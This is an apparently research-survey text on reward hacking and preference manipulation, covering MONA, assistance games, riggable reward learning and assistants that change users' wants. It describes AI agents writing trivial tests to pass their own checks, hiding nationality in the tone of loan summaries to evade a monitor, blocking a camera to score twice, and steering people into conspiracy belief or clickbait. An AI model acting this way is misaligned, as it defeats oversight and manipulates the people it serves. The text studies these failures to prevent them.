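Ordinary reinforcement learning (every reward counts)
   action 1 --> state 1 --> state 2 --> state 3
                   |           |           |
                   v           v           v
                reward 1    reward 2    reward 3

MONA, when choosing action 1 (only these two count)
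   action 1 --> state 1 --> state 2 --> state 3
                   |
                   v
         reward 1 and approval 1
```

In ordinary training, the agent's first action affects later states, and those states affect rewards that the agent is maximising. The agent therefore has an incentive to control both the states and the rewards. In MONA, the first action still affects later states, but those states don't affect the reward or approval for that action, so the agent has no incentive to control the later states or rewards.

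The action can still affect the approval through the present state. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can still gain by making a human rater believe that the action will turn out well. The agent has lost only the incentive to influence her now so that she gives more favourable ratings later.

MONA was tested in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem, so the agent's own tests helped determine its reward. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs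 of each method, ordinary training earned more reward, but MONA's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The second setting was a two-step loan decision. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct label and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

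The ordinary agent scored above that limit and almost never set off a monitor for mentions of nationality. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with identical finances, and then to read the tone of its own descriptions. Changing the nationality in the application sharply reduced its score. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score.

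In the third experiment, called Camera Dropbox, an agent on a four-by-four grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The agent could block the camera with a box, push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but one-step agents with accurate approval did not. Retraining with MONA also corrected an agent that had always blocked the camera, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the trick. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agents needed to look further ahead to do the task well.

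### Approval that depends on outcomes

These guarantees depend on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest for the judge to predict how she would finish the task herself and approve only actions that would help her. In most cases, though, they prefer her to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task, without seeing what happens. She could also delegate the prediction to a market of traders, but traders might notice a hidden clue to nationality and bet on a high reward without telling her why. If she lets the agent finish the task, observes the reward and uses it as her approval, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

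The loan experiment shows the danger, because the agent could still steer a decision-maker that it couldn't change. The researchers replaced the approval with the result that a frozen copy of the model got when it decided from the agent's summary. The agent again wrote nationality into the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to tone.

Liang and colleagues proposed the hindsight ratings that worked for the shopping chatbot as a remedy for flattery, which can happen within a single step. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that rating actions by their outcomes can bring back multi-step hacks. They would keep approval based on foresight and address single-step hacks in other ways, such as helping people judge an AI system's work better. Hindsight ratings are safer when they depend on something the AI system can't change, such as a television's resolution, than when they depend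 on an outcome determined by someone it can influence.

MONA has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't prevent flattery within a single step. The chatbot in the simulated therapy conversations was already trained to optimize only one step ahead, and it still learned to encourage harmful habits. MONA would stop Alice's assistant from learning to annoy her this week to get higher ratings next month. But if she enjoys each soothing reply when she rates it, a month of such replies could change her even if the assistant is never rewarded for planning ahead.

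Farquhar and colleagues also point out that a one-step agent may take the first step of a longer hack because that step happens to rate well by itself. They recommend steps no larger than the judge can evaluate accurately. The method also reduces performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that surprise the judge. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled expert players until its value became clear. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

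### When the approval is learned

In most of the Camera Dropbox experiments, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task correctly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) compared this "oracle" approval with noisy and deliberately misspecified versions, and with approval learned from examples. The learned judge consisted of two simple classifiers. One predicted the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it belonged to the camera-blocking hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

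| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with oracle approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original researchers released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the training. The third is Heath's own result, from a judge that was trained on 512 examples and had its probabilities adjusted to match observed frequencies. Heath gives no comparable rates for noisy or misspecified approval.

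The zero in the third row is weak evidence of safety. The agent failed at the intended task in most episodes, and an agent that can't push one box into a hole may not be able to block a camera first. Heath trained for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. Heath therefore asks whether MONA constrained the agent or the learned judge was too weak to teach it anything.

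The learned judge also had help, because its second classifier learned from examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant for cases in which nobody can recognise the hack. A longer run would show whether learned approval can remove the behaviour if it started with an agent already skilled at blocking the camera and used a judge trained without examples of the hack.

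## Assistants that infer a person's goals and may also move them

The agents in the previous section pursued a judge's rating. In an assistance game, the agent's reward is instead how well things go by the person's standards. The agent doesn't know those standards and has to infer them from what she says and does, so her approval matters only as evidence of what they are.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed this design. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from her actions by assuming that she pursues it as efficiently as she can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in building an assistant with the ordinary method. A robot that sees its owner want coffee every morning might come to want coffee itself, when it should be getting coffee for her. And someone who makes coffee as efficiently as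 possible is a poor teacher, because she won't stop to show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies.

### A shared reward that only one player knows

The game has two players, a person and a robot, and runs as follows:

1. Chance sets the initial state of the world, s, and a number θ that determines the person's reward. Only she observes θ, but both players know how likely each value is.
2. Both players see the state and choose their actions, a_H and a_R.
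3. Both earn the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and see what the other did.
4. The world moves to its next state, and steps 2 and 3 repeat. θ stays the same throughout.

Here θ stands only for the person's reward, which is narrower than the cognitive state of earlier sections.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

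Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each item is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot infers that she probably prefers staples by a wide margin and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. At either boundary, making one of each and making two of the item she prefers both lead to a total value of 51.

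The shared reward therefore gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the designer does not need to specify either behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. The robot learned the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones.

### Why misleading her doesn't pay

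Now suppose the person wants either only paperclips or only staples, and the robot thinks the two are equally likely. Before making its batch, the robot can offer her a box and ask whether she wants more of the same. It can open the box and show her the paperclips inside, or it can keep the box sealed and assure her that it holds exactly what she needs.

| What the robot does | Chance she says yes | What her answer reveals | Best batch | Value to her |
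|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows her the paperclips | 50% | Which item she wants | 90 of that item | 90 |
| Makes the false promise | 100% | Nothing | 50 of each | 50 |

An agent that seeks approval makes the promise because she always says yes, while the assistance robot shows her the paperclips so that it can make the right batch.

The difference comes from how the robot interprets her answer. By Bayes' rule, a yes multiplies the odds that she wants paperclips by

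P(yes | she wants paperclips) / P(yes | she wants staples).

If she hears the promise, she says yes regardless of what she wants, so this ratio is 1, the odds stay even, and the robot learns nothing from her approval. Lying about the finished batch doesn't help either, because 90 staples are worth nothing to someone who wants paperclips, whatever the robot tells her.

The argument only works if the robot accurately models what causes her answers. If it took every yes at face value, it would treat a yes it got by making a false promise as information about her.

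Even an assistant with an accurate model may have reasons to hide things from the person it helps. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines games in which the person and the assistant may not see everything that matters, and finds three such reasons. One is to communicate private information. For example, an assistant that knows a supplier is unreliable might leave it off the list it shows. Another reason arises when the person chooses whatever gives the best immediate reward. The assistant can then learn her preferences by hiding some information and seeing what she picks without it. This reason disappears if she plays optimally or has a way to tell the assistant what she prefers.

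The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose someone usually picks the better option but makes more errors when she has complete information. An assistant that shares her reward may then suppress some of that information to make her decision easier.

In all three cases, the assistant interferes because this gets the person more of what she wants, though it can also destroy information she could have used. So an observer who sees an assistant hiding facts can't conclude that it is seeking approval.

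### Wants that vary but don't respond

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ, the person's preference, as fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets it change from round to round. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both earn a reward between 0 and 1.

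Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players' total reward with what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned on the same sequence of preferences. Over enough rounds, their algorithms earn at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of that amount. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share, given a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

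These guarantees cover changing wants only if the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that they fail if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. In one example, the person has three possible preferences but only two signals, and the players score a point when the assistant guesses the preference correctly. Some fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight to give up on the rarest preference, would have averaged at least two thirds of a point per round. The adversary can hold the players to an average of half a point, which leaves them at least a sixth of a point per round short however long they play.

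That adversary makes the person harder to serve, whereas an assistant that could affect her preferences would have a reason to make her easier to serve. Neither version of the game includes this possibility. The performance measure wouldn't detect it either, because the comparison uses the preferences that actually occurred. An assistant that had changed her preferences would score well as long as it served the new ones well.

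The office example changes once the robot can affect what she wants. Suppose it can make 60 paperclips or 90 staples, and it knows that she wants only paperclips. If her wants are fixed, its best batch is 60 paperclips, worth 60. But suppose it can first spend some time praising staples, which would make her want only staples and still leave it time to make 80. If the reward depends on what she wants when the batch arrives, as in a real-time objective, the robot earns 80 by changing what she wants, so it does. It would earn nothing that way if the reward depended on what she wanted at the start.

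The robot correctly infers what she wants both before and after it changes her preferences, and she knows exactly what she is getting. Better inference would only make it better at choosing whose preferences to change.

### Learning that the agent can steer

A robot can also influence its target by choosing how to learn about it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that pursue a reward function while they are still learning what it is. Its example is a child who chooses a career by asking a parent and then aims for whichever career the first answer names. Becoming a banker is easy and earns 10 points if banking is the goal. Becoming a doctor is harder and earns 1 point if medicine is the goal.

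The definitions use a history h, which records everything the agent has done and seen, and an environment μ, which determines how the world responds to its actions. A learning process gives the probability P(R | h) of each reward function R after each complete history h.

The process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on which environment the agent is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

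summed over the possible environments. The agent's actions can then reveal the reward function but not determine it. The process is unriggable if the average reward function it will arrive at,

Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy π the agent could follow, from any point onwards. The first sum runs over complete histories and the second over reward functions. If the average depends on the policy, the process is riggable.

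Whether the child's process is riggable depends on what the parents would say. If they are sure to agree, asking either one just reveals a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, then both answers are equally likely whichever parent the child asks. The process is then unriggable, but the choice of parent still determines the career when the parents disagree. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the process is riggable, and the child asks the mother.

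Rigging can make the agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father yields only 1. Yet asking the father is better by both standards, 10 to 9 by the banker's and 1 to 0 by the doctor's, and the child knows this in advance. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts such a loss.

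An unriggable process can still give an agent a reason to influence its reward. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward. Either way, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But reversing the reward lets the agent succeed by losing, which is much easier.

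Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on the career problem in a small grid. Money lay one step north of the starting point and a stethoscope one step south, and every move lost the agent 0.1 points. The father stood one step west and the mother two steps east. An agent that had asked neither parent gave the two careers equal weight. For comparison, a second agent pursued the career the mother would have named if the agent had gone straight to her, which the researchers treated as the correct answer.

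| What the agent expects | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its score by its own standard | Its score by the mother's answer | The second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Walks to the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

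In the first row, the ordinary agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it could predict. In the second row, it avoids asking because the answer would commit it to the harder career. An assistant with such a process might never ask Alice whether she still wants to eat well, because if she said yes, it would have the harder job.

An assistance game with a fixed θ is uninfluenceable, because chance settles what the person wants before the robot acts. The robot therefore gained nothing from the false promise. But if the target is whatever Alice wants after months with her assistant, soothing her influences the target, just as asking the parent who will give the easier answer does.

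The second agent illustrates Armstrong and colleagues' remedy, which they explain with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. An agent that must maximise the reward function written there an hour ago can't influence its target, but one that must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own. Armstrong and colleagues instead set the target as what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but this doesn't change the target.

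This remedy requires the designer to choose a default course of events. In the grid, the default was a walk to the mother, so the father's opinion never counted. The designer may also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. If Alice can correct her assistant's idea of what she wants, the assistant may gain by influencing her corrections. Making the target uninfluenceable means settling much more before she starts using the assistant.

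### A robot that changes a person's goal to finish the task

An uninfluenceable target prevents a robot from redefining success, but the person's own actions can still help or hinder it. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, simulated a robot arm that a person steers remotely. At each moment, the arm carries out the average of her command, u_H, and the robot's, u_R:

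u = 0.5 u_R + 0.5 u_H.

In the first simulation, the person wants to put an object in one of three trays and hasn't noticed that only one has room. In the second, she wants to move the gripper straight to a cup, but the robot knows that grasps fail less often if the gripper moves above the cup first and then descends. Each time, the robot tries to complete the task successfully with as little intervention as possible. Its reward in the tray task is

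−(x − θ\*)ᵀ Q (x − θ\*) − uᵀRu − ‖u − u_H‖²,

where x is the arm's position and θ\* is the tray with room. The first term penalises distance from that tray, the second penalises effort and the third penalises overriding the person. Q and R set the weights of the first two.

This formula doesn't directly reward the robot for changing her goal, but her goal determines her commands. As long as she steers towards a full tray, the robot has to override her or miss the right tray. If it changes her goal early, they both steer towards the same tray and both penalties shrink. In terms of the path criterion, a path runs from the robot's action through her goal and her next command to the robot's reward.

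To use that path, the robot needs to predict how her goal will change. For each setting, Tian and colleagues recorded 50 simulated demonstrations in which the robot acted at random, and trained a transformer on them to predict the changes. The robot then used these predictions to learn a policy through reinforcement learning.

Tian and colleagues compared this robot, which used a learned model of how the person learns, with one that knew the true rule for her learning, one that assumed her goal never changes, and one that disturbed her commands at random. The robot with the learned model intervened strongly at first and brought her goal into line with its own. It then needed to help less, and the task went better. The robot that assumed a fixed goal pushed too weakly to change her mind. It worked against her for a while, then carried out her commands unaltered. The paper plots these differences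 over time but gives no summary figures.

In the assistance game, the person's wants were in fact fixed, which removed the incentive to change her. Here, the robot's planning falsely assumed that her wants were fixed, which kept it from discovering that changing her would help. This protection is unreliable, because an agent that learns by trial and error with real people can find out that influence works without any model of how they change. The unpenalised recommender in the simulation of shifting tastes learned this way.

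The result also depends on how easily the simulated people change their minds. One type uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about her own goal, treating the arm's movement as evidence of where she wants to go even though the robot partly caused it. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she wants the tray with room, and the robot produces a movement that is three times as likely if that is her goal as if it isn't. Her odds go from 20:80 to 60:80, a probability of about 43 per cent. A second such movement takes them to 180:80, or about 69 per cent. A real person might instead notice that the arm isn't following her and push harder.

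In the tray task, the influence looks benign. The person wanted to put the object away but didn't know which tray had room, and she would probably thank the robot for steering her to it. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that her reward could be seen as constant, with only her subgoals changing. But they also assume that the robot knows best. Its reward contains θ\* but no term for whether she would agree, so if θ\* specified the wrong tray, the robot would push her towards it in the same way. They add that if a person has a bias the model doesn't allow for, such as short-sightedness, the robot may influence her in ways nobody intended.

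Their experiment with real people instead tested whether a robot could teach them to operate an arm. Twelve people first provided data on how users learn the arm's behaviour. Ten others then used hand gestures to guide the arm around four points on a table. The researchers had given the arm a bias in one direction, and in one condition the robot initially exaggerated this bias so that people would learn it faster. Participants' commands were closer to optimal with this teaching than without it (p = 0.001), but they didn't report that their control or understanding had improved more.

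This is evidence that a robot can change people's skill, and perhaps their beliefs about a machine, without their noticing the improvement, but not that it can change what people want. In the teaching simulations, the robot's reward explicitly included bringing the person's understanding closer to the truth, whereas in the tray task the robot influenced the person only as a means of finishing the job.

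### A partner that blocks a job she might come to like

In the cooking game that Carroll and colleagues use, modelled on the video game *Overcooked*, the robot knows the player's preferences exactly, so it doesn't need to infer them. A robot that aims to satisfy her initial preference for plates still gains by keeping her away from onions, because handling onions would make her like that job and deliver fewer plates.

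The target in this example is uninfluenceable because the robot can't change what her initial taste was. The robot in the tray task moved the person towards a goal the designer had chosen, while this one keeps her taste as it was at the start. In both cases, the incentive to influence the person comes from what that person will do next.

The example is a thought experiment, and its point values limit how far the robot would go. A finished soup is worth 25 points, while each plate she delivers adds at most 1 point by her initial taste. Losing one soup would cancel the bonuses from about 25 plates, so blocking her raises the robot's score only when it barely slows the kitchen down. A robot that served her current taste would face a similar limit, since turning her from plates to onions adds at most 2 points per soup. The incentive would be stronger if her enjoyment were worth more points relative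 to the soups.

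## Two worked examples of serving wants that can change

The kitchen example has so many parts that readers can't easily separate the effect of the robot's target from the value of a soup. Carroll and colleagues, who designed it, also built smaller examples, most with a person who has two cognitive states and an AI system that has two actions. In these, a reader can work out by hand what each target rewards.

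### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step, Bob's AI system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system then does nothing for a step, he goes back to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob never wants to be shown conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a believer, while converted Bob always wants to be shown them, even if he were to stop believing.

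| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

The scores for doing nothing come from another example, about an AI fitness trainer, that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to this one.

Suppose Bob starts as his ordinary self and the target is real-time, so each step's score is what Bob thinks of it at that step. The first showing loses 100 points because ordinary Bob scores it. Each later showing gains 100 because he is a convert by then.

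| Steps | Shows conspiracy theories every time | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |
| H | 100H − 200 | 10H |

Influence does worse over one or two steps and better from the third step onwards. Any value from 0 to 33 in place of 10 would give the same turning point.

A final target scores the whole run by what Bob wants at the end. Over a single step, showing him the material converts him, and converted Bob scores that step at 100. Doing nothing leaves ordinary Bob, who scores it at 10. Influencing Bob therefore gets the higher score immediately, and ordinary Bob's score of −100 for being shown the material is not counted. The usual argument for a final target is that people judge an experience better in hindsight. That argument ignores the possibility that the experience changed the person judging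 it.

An initial target scores every step by Bob's state at the start, so the result depends on when the system learned what he wants. If it learned from ordinary Bob, each showing is worth −100 and the system leaves him alone. If someone had already converted him, each showing is worth 100 and the system never stops. Without the system, he would return to his ordinary self after one step, so the system keeps him converted. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, a term they borrow from debates about whether advanced AI could freeze a whole society's values and apply to one person dealing with one system.

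Suppose converted Bob occasionally reverts by chance. He would object to another showing, but the system still counts it as worth 100 and converts him again. Asking him from time to time what he wants may not help, because converted Bob will ask for more. A therapy chatbot could do similar harm to a user who initially approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot trained on that approval would encourage those ways of thinking even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

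### When a long horizon makes influence pay

Carroll and colleagues generalise the real-time result in a theorem. It applies to a model with finitely many states and actions in which:

- the person has exactly two cognitive states, the original θ_A and the changed θ_B
- every action has a certain result
- she changes only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach
- the change is permanent.

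Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time score per step, over an unlimited run, when the system follows policy π from world state s and the person starts in cognitive state θ. Write s₀ for the starting state of the world and s_B for its state just after the influence. Suppose there is a policy π for which

r̄(π, s_B, θ_B) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_A) > ε,

where ε is a positive number and the maximum covers every policy π′ that never changes her. Then for any long enough horizon, every policy that is optimal for the real-time target changes her.

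If the system can satisfy the changed person better on average than it could ever satisfy the original one, a system that is patient enough will change the person. Reaching the point of influence takes a fixed number of steps, so the loss along the way is limited, while the gain afterwards keeps accumulating. In Bob's case, the first showing loses 110 points compared with doing nothing, and each later showing gains 90, so two later showings more than make up the loss.

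The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he changes back when the system stops. Influencing him still benefits the system because the action that keeps him converted also earns the points. If keeping a person changed took separate work, that work would reduce the gain.

The theorem doesn't specify how long "long enough" is. If changing someone lost the system 1,000 points and then gained it one point per step, the system would need more than 1,000 steps to come out ahead. The theorem also doesn't cover cases where the changed person is harder to satisfy. But people do differ in how easy they are to satisfy, and the theorem requires only a lasting difference in the system's favour. The simulated recommender had such a difference built in, because some tastes were easier to serve than others.

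### Why a short horizon is no cure

Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show a problem with short horizons, which the theorem might suggest using. Clickbait gets more engagement at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. The scores here are invented for illustration.

| | News | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 2 | 3 |
| Disillusioned reader | 1 | 0 |

Suppose one piece of clickbait disillusions the reader for the rest of the run. A recommender that looks one step ahead shows clickbait, because it scores 3 and news scores 2. Over three steps, clickbait followed by two news items scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, while three news items score 6. The best sequence is two news items and then clickbait, which scores 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 because no steps remain in which lost trust could lower the score.

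If the three-step horizon is the length of the whole run, the reader sees that clickbait at the last step. If the horizon is only how far ahead the recommender plans, and it runs indefinitely and makes a new plan at every step, she sees only news, because each plan puts clickbait last and the recommender carries out only the first item.

According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also reward other kinds of influence. A recommender with a longer horizon might learn to build up a user's addiction over weeks, which one that optimizes only one step ahead can't learn to do. Nobody has established how often deployed recommenders learn such strategies.

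A longer horizon therefore makes more kinds of influence possible, gives the system more time to make up for initial losses, and includes more of the long-term harm in the score. These effects can work against each other even for a single kind of influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. The system has to choose one course at the start and keep to it.

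| Horizon | Total for influence | Total for doing nothing | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Do nothing |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Do nothing |

A developer who checked only horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive and miss the one in between.

A short horizon also doesn't undo past changes. A one-step system doesn't convert ordinary Bob, but if he has already been converted, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories.

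Developers can also underestimate a system's horizon. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session, and its developers keep retraining the predictor on sessions with the latest version. The recommender chooses one video at a time, but the prediction includes whatever later recommendations lead the user to watch. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle is equivalent to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning procedure that alternates between estimating the value of a policy and improving it. With accurate enough predictions, the recommender ends up with the policy that maximises watch time over the session. Carroll and colleagues suggest treating the longest period covered by the metric as the system's effective horizon. They also caution that the effect may be weaker in practice because predictions are imprecise,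 audiences change, and platforms filter and reorder recommendations. This retraining cycle doesn't need developers to choose between competing versions, unlike the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues tested.

### Derek and the life of a poet

If the system learns Bob's wants before anyone converts him, the initial target works well for him. A case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) raises a problem for the same target. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

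An assistant with an initial target encourages Derek to become a poet, because he wanted that when the assistant learned his wants. He becomes a poet, his cognitive state changes, and he now scores each step of his life at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because its target still uses his original scores. After 50 steps as a poet, he has lost 500 points by his current standard, while the assistant's score has kept rising. The loss per step could be any size, so serving someone's initial wants can leave them arbitrarily badly off by their later wants.

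Derek's change of heart doesn't affect the assistant's score, which would be just as high if he enjoyed being a poet. By the path criterion, the change is a side effect. So is Bob's lock-in, since each showing earns 100 whatever he comes to think.

In another example, the assistant changes what a person wants in order to give him what he originally wanted. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can raise his aim to three or four by making him anxious about dehydration. An assistant that serves his initial wish for two units has to make him aim for three. Charlie then drinks two units, which his original self would score at 0, the best possible score. But his new self scores it at −5, worse than the −1 he started with. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is a little implausible, but it shows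 the full causal path: what the assistant tells Charlie changes his aim, which changes how much he drinks and then the score.

A system that serves a person's original wants as a fixed target can therefore either preserve those wants or change them. It has an incentive to preserve them when people who keep their original wants do most to fulfil them, as in the kitchen example. It changes the person's wants when fulfilling the original ones requires the person to want different things, or causes them to.

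The table shows the best policy for each target, with Bob as his ordinary self and the reader as trusting at the start.

| Target | Bob, over three or more steps | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Convert him | Encourage poetry until the last step, then stop | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry throughout | Clickbait throughout |

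The final target's policy for Derek makes sense if he recovers his old ambition once the encouragement stops. He then ends up admiring poets and approving of all the time he spent as one, although he disliked being a poet at the time.

No target in the table does well in all three cases, so a designer who chose one because it handled Bob or Derek well could get a bad result elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets and find faults in every one, including some that restrict changes in the person or require all her possible selves to agree.

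### An idealised judge

A privileged target scores everything by one cognitive state, θ\*, that the designer considers authoritative:

maximise E[Σ R_θ\*(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})].

The state θ\* could be the person's own in a calm and well-informed moment, or one that she will never reach. An example of the latter is "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to aim for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

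The initial target is the special case of a privileged target in which θ\* is the state the person starts in. Derek's example requires only that the target stay fixed while he changes, so his ambition need not have come first. If the target is instead what Derek would want when calm and well informed, and he would still choose poetry, the assistant also makes him a poet. Living that life then moves his wants away from the idealised ones.

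This may not be a mistake. Carroll and colleagues say there is nothing wrong with a privileged target if the chosen scores lead to good behaviour. If the idealised Derek has the authority to decide, he has accepted the unhappiness for the sake of the poems.

But in their model, even an idealised judge can't mark an outcome down for Derek's misery or for the assistant having made him want something else. The function R_θ\* scores the state of the world and the system's action, and doesn't take Derek's actual state of mind as an input. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express wishes about being influenced, and suggest letting the scores depend on changes in the person's state. With that addition, an idealised judge who cared about Derek's later unhappiness could reject the plan. The problem that privileged targets inherit is therefore most serious for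 those that define success only by events in the outside world, such as the number of poems written.

### If the target read only wants

These results are not yet about intent targets, because θ also contains beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would produce if run on that person in their current state. The 100 for converted Bob is therefore the rating he would give, so a target built on it is partly an approval target.

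Suppose θ held only wants, and the target scored each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct, an option Carroll and colleagues suggest. If Bob wants conspiracy theories because he thinks they are true, a correctly informed Bob would not want them in either state. Showing them would then always score −100, so the system would no longer gain by misleading him. The same is true of the clickbait example if the reader clicks only because the headline misleads her.

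The incentive can return if Bob comes to enjoy the theories as stories, knowing that they are false. His wants have then changed, and the original scores could apply again. But adding those scores is harder to justify for wants than for approval. A company that trains on ratings adds ordinary Bob's −100 to converted Bob's 100 because its training procedure adds up ratings. Wants have no such common unit, so what each Bob prefers doesn't determine whether satisfying converted Bob counts for ten times as much as satisfying ordinary Bob. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether anyone can make such comparisons between a person's selves, and whether it makes sense to add up well-being over time.

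The real-time result depends on that comparison. Suppose each Bob's preferred action scores 1 and the other action scores 0. Doing nothing for H steps then scores H. Showing conspiracy theories throughout scores 0 for the first step and 1 for each of the others, a total of H − 1, so it scores lower than doing nothing at every horizon. With a final target, the two policies tie at H. This also removes the incentive to influence Bob, because at least one optimal policy doesn't influence him.

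Rescaling doesn't help when some wants are harder to fulfil than others. If the scale runs from the worst to the best that Alice can imagine, her wish for good health might reach only 0.5 per step with the best help available, while a settled taste for burgers could reach 1. The theorem's condition then holds again. The theorem therefore still holds when θ contains only wants, but it applies to an intent target only after the designer has chosen a scale for comparing those wants.

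Carroll and colleagues give another example in which no want needs to change. The person's original self scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. Her changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer that the system do nothing, and by the same margin, but the system scores highest on the real-time target by influencing her at every step except the last. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 15, while influencing her twice and then doing nothing scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The changed self's scores are both 20 points higher, which may come from a good mood that raises every rating, like the one Alice was in after the assistant flattered her. The higher ratings count as a gain under an approval target. Under an intent target that depends only on which outcomes she prefers, they give the system no reason to influence her.

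The results about initial targets are more robust, because these targets use one set of scores throughout and never compare one self with another. For Derek, the remaining question is whether his wants change or only his mood. He wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. If he is now unhappy but still wants to write, the assistant has given him what he wanted. If he now wants to stop, his wants have changed, and an assistant that serves only his initial wants still ignores what he wants now.

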